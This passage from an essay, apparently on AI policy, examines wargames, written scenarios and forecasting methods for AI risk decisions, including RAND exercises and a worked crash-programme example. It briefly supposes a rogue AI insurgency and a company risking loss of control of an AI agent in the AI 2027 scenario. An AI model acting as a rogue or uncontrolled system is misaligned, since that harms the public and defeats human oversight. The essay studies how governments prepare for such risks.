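It is harder to decide whether to pay to close the gap. Backup systems for water and power would also help against ordinary hackers, so a government might buy them without knowing how likely a robot insurgency is. Players also suggested attacking the rogue AI with electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. It would be hard to justify developing those weapons for this purpose without some idea of how likely that scenario is.

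Viral Uplift, the scenario about an AI-designed virus, produced a similar mixture. Across its ten runs, Shenk and colleagues found that the advice depended on whether players thought AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a complete game changer. Players also had to judge whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

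Early warning would help against a natural pandemic too, so the case for it doesn't depend much on what AI can do. Restricting AI models could slow useful research, and the case for it is stronger if AI gives an attacker abilities that textbooks and ordinary software don't. Laboratory tests can measure that better than players in a discussion can. The scenario may also have favoured early warning, because it began with a virus that had already escaped. If it had begun with a group trying to buy equipment, players might have put intelligence work first.

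### Practising for a crisis

A rehearsal mainly helps the people who take part. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Current or former government officials filled the other 17, including all 11 in the last run. The analysts may have been just as good at spotting gaps, but most of them would not take part in the response to a real crisis.

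Practice can also teach the wrong lesson if the exercise leaves out a difficulty that officials would face in a real crisis. For example, players who are told in the second turn who carried out the attack may get used to waiting for an answer that a real government might never get. Officials could guard against this by rehearsing versions in which the evidence stays ambiguous or points to the wrong country.

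Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again, giving players some of what the earlier groups lacked. Future players might be able to attribute the attack quickly, or might start with better-protected infrastructure. Others might criticise a response plan written by RAND. If groups with quick attribution still couldn't agree on a response, attribution would look less valuable than the first four groups thought. But RAND would have to be careful not to make the imaginary capability work too well. Players who receive a perfect answer within an hour will find it useful, but real investigators might need weeks and still be only 70% sure.

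### Finding the weak steps in a plan

The AI Futures Project tests a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each government or company would do what the plan requires. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for managing AGI fail this test.

The group found a problem in its own work this way. It wanted a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. But a robust agreement would need technology for checking that both sides were complying, much of which didn't exist. So the group revised the story to include an earlier crash effort to develop it. The group also changed its views about which policies should come first in the real world.

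They apply the same test to the goal of beating China to AGI by asking, as the writer Gwern did, "Then what?" Suppose the United States shows off its AGI and China's leaders respond with an emergency programme that will catch up in a year. The United States could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, selling China access to the AGI or simply enjoying fast economic growth. Each has different risks, and planners who stop at "win the race" haven't decided which to choose.

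Another example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In the October 2027 crisis of *AI 2027*, the leading company has to either risk losing control of Agent-4 or let China catch up, and a liability law does little to help it avoid that choice. The group accepts that such a law might still work well against other dangers, such as criminals misusing a public model. The test at least clarifies the disagreement, because supporters and critics can now argue about which danger they expect and whether liability would reduce it.

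A plan that survives an exercise isn't necessarily good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should ask for one, but shouldn't hire every builder who has one. Tetlock's experiments with scenarios suggest that writing one can also make its authors too confident. Assuming that everyone follows their incentives can mislead too. One reader of the proposal objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so a personal insult could change a country's policy even if its interests stayed the same.

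The writer of a scenario also controls both the plan and everyone's response to it. A writer who likes a treaty may unintentionally have China keep it. A live opponent who wants to break the treaty would be a harder test, provided the opponent is allowed to win. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend ensuring that the sponsor's side can lose and that the opposing side can defeat the ideas under test.

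### Should a government start a crash programme?

Suppose the American government is considering a crash programme to build AGI before China. In this invented example, the programme does 2 units of harm whatever happens, because China's response adds instability and raises the risk of conflict. It brings 10 units of benefit if the first-mover advantage lasts, and none if China soon catches up.

If p is the chance that the advantage lasts, the expected benefit is 10p − 2, which is positive only if p is above 20%. The government should expect to lose 1 unit by starting the programme if p is 10%, and to gain 3 units if p is 50%.

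The exercises don't provide a value for p. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues left it to the players' opinions, and most of the other games, scenarios and models assume how much a lead is worth.

A sponsor could ask the players to estimate the chance of a lasting advantage, but the average would depend on who took part. Suppose six of 12 players say 40% and the other six say 5%. The average is 22.5%, just enough to justify the programme. If one of the players who said 40% were replaced by someone who said 5%, the average would fall to 19.6%, too low to justify it. A larger group would give a steadier average, but it would still be an average of opinions.

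People who agree on p can still disagree about the programme. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that decision makers who accept the same forecast may weigh security risks and benefits differently. A general who values a lasting lead at 40 units instead of 10 would support the programme if p were above 5%. A diplomat who values the lead at 10 units but puts the added instability at 6 would want p to be at least 60%.

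An exercise can still improve the calculation by revealing possibilities it left out. A live China team might respond to the programme by blockading Taiwan, which the designers had never considered. Analysts could then study whether a real blockade was plausible and what it would cost, since the exercise would not establish either.

### Turning scenarios into questions

One way to get better probabilities is to combine scenarios with forecasting. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argue that the methods have opposite weaknesses. Scenarios cover a wide range of futures without showing which is likely, while forecasters can give good probabilities only for narrow questions. Their method has five steps:

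1. Choose the most important uncertainties and combine their extremes into a few different futures.
2. Work backwards from each future to the events that would lead to it.
3. Turn the early events into precise questions. A clairvoyant should be able to answer each one without asking what it means.
4. Have skilled forecasters give probabilities and update them as news arrives.
5. Use the forecasts and results to revise the scenarios, then write new questions.

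They illustrate this with four futures for China in 2050 from a RAND study. One question for the "Triumphant China" future was whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. No single answer could settle what China would be like in 2050, so they recommend asking a varied group of questions and looking for a common direction in the answers.

*Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried a version of this in 2020. CSET researchers wrote three scenarios for 2025 that differed in US-China tensions and in how well the AI industry was doing. They broke each scenario into near-term predictors, found measurable statistics for them and asked a crowd to forecast the statistics. They then compared the forecasts with a simple extension of past trends to see where the crowd expected a change. The early results favoured two outcomes,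 both with rising tensions and more Pentagon spending on AI research.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) describes a more detailed procedure, developed by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Analysts first agree on the issue and timescale with the people who will use the results. They then write scenarios, break them into causes and observable signals, and turn the signals into forecasting questions, which they arrange on a map. They select questions by "value of information", meaning how much an answer could improve a decision. They feed the forecasts back into the scenarios and brief policymakers in time for their planning decisions.

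For the crash programme, the planners would first have to define a lasting advantage. They might count an advantage as lasting if China still can't match American AI on a set of militarily important tests three years after the United States reaches AGI. They can't wait for that result, so they need earlier signs. They might ask whether, by the end of 2027, a Chinese developer will match the best American model on a named test within three months of that model's release.

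Suppose the planners start with a 30% chance that an American advantage would last. They give China a 30% chance of passing this early test if the advantage would last, and an 80% chance if it wouldn't. China's overall chance of passing is then 65% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8).

| What the planners know | Chance that the advantage would last | Expected benefit of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| No answer yet | 30% | +1 |
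| China passes the test | 14% | −0.6 |
| China fails the test | 60% | +4 |

The question is worth asking because the answer would change the decision. If the planners wait, they will start the programme only if China fails the test, which has a 35% chance. Waiting is therefore worth 1.4 units (0.35 × 4), compared with 1 for starting now. They should wait if the delay would reduce that value by less than 0.4 units. In a real race the reduction might be larger, since a programme that starts a year late may be less likely to win.

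The planners may not need to wait for the result. If forecasters raised the chance of China passing from 65% to 85%, the chance of a lasting advantage would fall to about 21%, and the programme would barely be worthwhile. But a test that China was equally likely to pass in either case wouldn't help the planners judge the programme, however accurately people forecast the result.

The method still requires judgement, because someone has to estimate the 30% and 80% figures, and a Chinese model might do well on a public test without being much use to an army. Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. But the planners have written down what would change their minds, and they will find out in a year or so whether a Chinese model passed the test.

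Sarma and colleagues recommend also asking conditional questions, because a plain forecast doesn't show how a policy would change the outcome. The planners could ask how likely China is to announce its own crash programme if the United States starts one and if it doesn't. If the first figure is much higher, the American programme could create the race it was meant to win. But only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the United States will either start the programme or not.

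Organisations also have to keep such work going. CSET's forecasting project moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. By the time it closed, 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts, and 298 of its questions had scores. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* explains how intelligence analysts could build forecasting into the scenario planning they already do. A government that wants to add forecasting to its AI exercises will need to retain forecasters until the questions resolve.

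### Planning without a reliable probability

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed, is a way to compare policies when nobody can give a probability that the people in charge will accept. Analysts list the possible policies, uncertainties and goals, and specify a model that connects them. They run each policy through many combinations of the uncertain values, often thousands, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then change the policy to protect against those conditions, weigh the protection against its drawbacks, and test the revised policy in the same way.

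The calculation for the crash programme is simple enough to do by hand. In the earlier calculation, the programme decided who came first, but in practice it might only improve the odds of coming first, for example from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 percentage points. The table shows how likely a lasting advantage must be for the programme to be worthwhile, for different improvements in the odds and two levels of added instability.

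| Increase in the US chance of coming first | Programme costs 2 units | Programme costs 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 20% | 40% |
| 50 points | 40% | 80% |
| 30 points | 67% | Never pays |
| 15 points | Never pays | Never pays |

The programme is therefore not worth its cost if the United States would probably have come first anyway, or if even a huge effort wouldn't help it much. People arguing about whether the advantage would last could miss this. Even someone certain that it would last should reject a programme that costs 2 units and improves the odds of coming first by only 15 points.

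The planners could look for a cheaper policy, such as preparing sites and power supplies without starting the programme. If that cost 0.5 units and improved the odds by 10 points, its expected benefit would exceed its cost when the chance of a lasting advantage was above 50%. It could gain or lose at most 0.5 units, whereas the crash programme could lose 2. Robust decision making makes this trade-off clear and leaves the choice to the government. The number of boxes in which a policy fails doesn't measure how likely it is to fail, because the analysts chose the values in the table.

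Written scenarios can provide a smaller set of conditions for the same kind of test. GO-Science, the British government's science office, produced five for this purpose in *AI Scenarios 2030*, using different combinations of six major uncertainties. It left out any new action by the British government so that officials could add a policy to each scenario and see what changed. The real future will probably contain parts of several scenarios, so a policy that works in each of the five might still fail in a mixture.

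Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army, starts with an existing plan. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that could fail and would wreck the plan if they did. For each of these, they choose "signposts" that would warn them it was failing, "shaping actions" to help it hold, and "hedging actions" in case it fails.

The crash programme assumes, among other things, that China can't quickly steal the result. A signpost might be the discovery of a spy at a leading laboratory, and a shaping action would be better security. As a hedge, the government could prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, which is part of the "rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose. These defences would be useful even if the United States came second.

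Signposts work only if someone has agreed to act on them. Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for governments to reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They would match the evidence to the decision, using changes in the job market for employment policy, for example, and new capabilities for security policy. A trigger should be specific enough that officials can't keep explaining it away after it happens.

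### Do exercises change what people do?

Downes-Martin and colleagues consider a wargame useful only if people with a stake in its subject act on what they learned, their actions have an observable effect on national security, and the participants gain something too. They add that usefulness can be negative, since people may act on a bad lesson.

Little published evidence shows that exercises about AI meet this standard. Intelligence Rising is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, but an evaluation of its effect on players was still forthcoming when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote about their 43 games. The facilitators themselves became more worried about a race after almost 200 hours of games, so an official who plays for one afternoon may not react the same way.

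Short written arguments seem to do little to change people's beliefs about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with experience or training in machine learning rated their agreement with various statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. A game or a long story might have more effect, because people spend longer with it and have to imagine making decisions. But these specialists had probably heard the arguments before, so a minister who is new to the subject might respond differently.

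The AI Futures Project's change of priorities is better evidence that an exercise can affect the people who write it. To test the effect on players, someone would need to randomly assign officials to a game or an ordinary briefing, record their views beforehand, and ask again several months later. Tracking their decisions would be even better, because an official might leave a game much more worried about cyberattacks and still approve the same budget.

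### The danger of encouraging a race

If exercises do influence governments, vivid stories about a race could make a race more likely. In the example, an official who puts the chance of a lasting advantage at 15% should reject the crash programme, because it would lose 0.5 units on average. If an engrossing afternoon playing a presidential adviser raises that estimate to 25%, the programme appears to gain 0.5 units on average. The official now supports a race without having learned anything about how long a lead would last. Officials in Beijing might then hear about the American exercise and take it as a sign of what Washington is planning.

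Exercises can also make racing look less attractive, as Intelligence Rising did for its facilitators. The effect may depend largely on how the story ends, and one ending of *AI 2027* is a warning against racing. Adding a third turn to Two Moonshots, in which China responded to the players' advice, might make racing look less attractive to them or alarm them into racing harder. Nobody would know which without measuring the players' views.

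RAND's organisers say they aren't trying to predict a race, and Girven describes the goal as "preparedness". *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) defends this approach with examples such as the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but hadn't planned for the hardest situations that might follow. They want leaders to debate rival AI strategies with humility while preparing for crises that could come this decade. Sarma and colleagues add that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

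This is a good defence of exercises that look for missing phone numbers, backup systems and response plans. It works less well for expensive preparations, because a government can't afford them all. Scoblic and Tetlock warn that addressing every imaginable threat would need a national security establishment so large that the country could do little else. To choose between preparations, officials need at least a rough idea of which crises are more likely.

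Preparing for a race can also be hard to distinguish from joining one. Chorev and Predd want steps that both reduce risk and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". A backup communications network is unlikely to alarm Beijing, but a huge reserve of computing power might, even if Washington built it only as a precaution.

RAND also wants to use its exercises for more than preparedness. Smith and colleagues say that once a scenario has been run enough times, the research team will look for trends and judge which policies are best. A policy that 90% of groups recommend may be good, or it may just sound good to people who have two hours and never see its effects. To tell the difference, RAND would have to test the policy against a capable opponent or compare it with evidence from outside the game.

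### Questions to ask before acting on an exercise

- What did the designers decide before anyone played, and would the conclusion change if they had decided differently?
- Who played the rival, and could they have defeated the plan?
- Who decided what worked, and did they have a stake in the answer?
- Did any group reach the opposite conclusion, and why?
- Which probability does the decision depend on, and did it come from evidence or from the players?
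- What could happen in the next year to show that a key assumption is wrong, and who is watching for it?
- If the exercise is misleading, how much would it cost to act on it, and could the government change course later?
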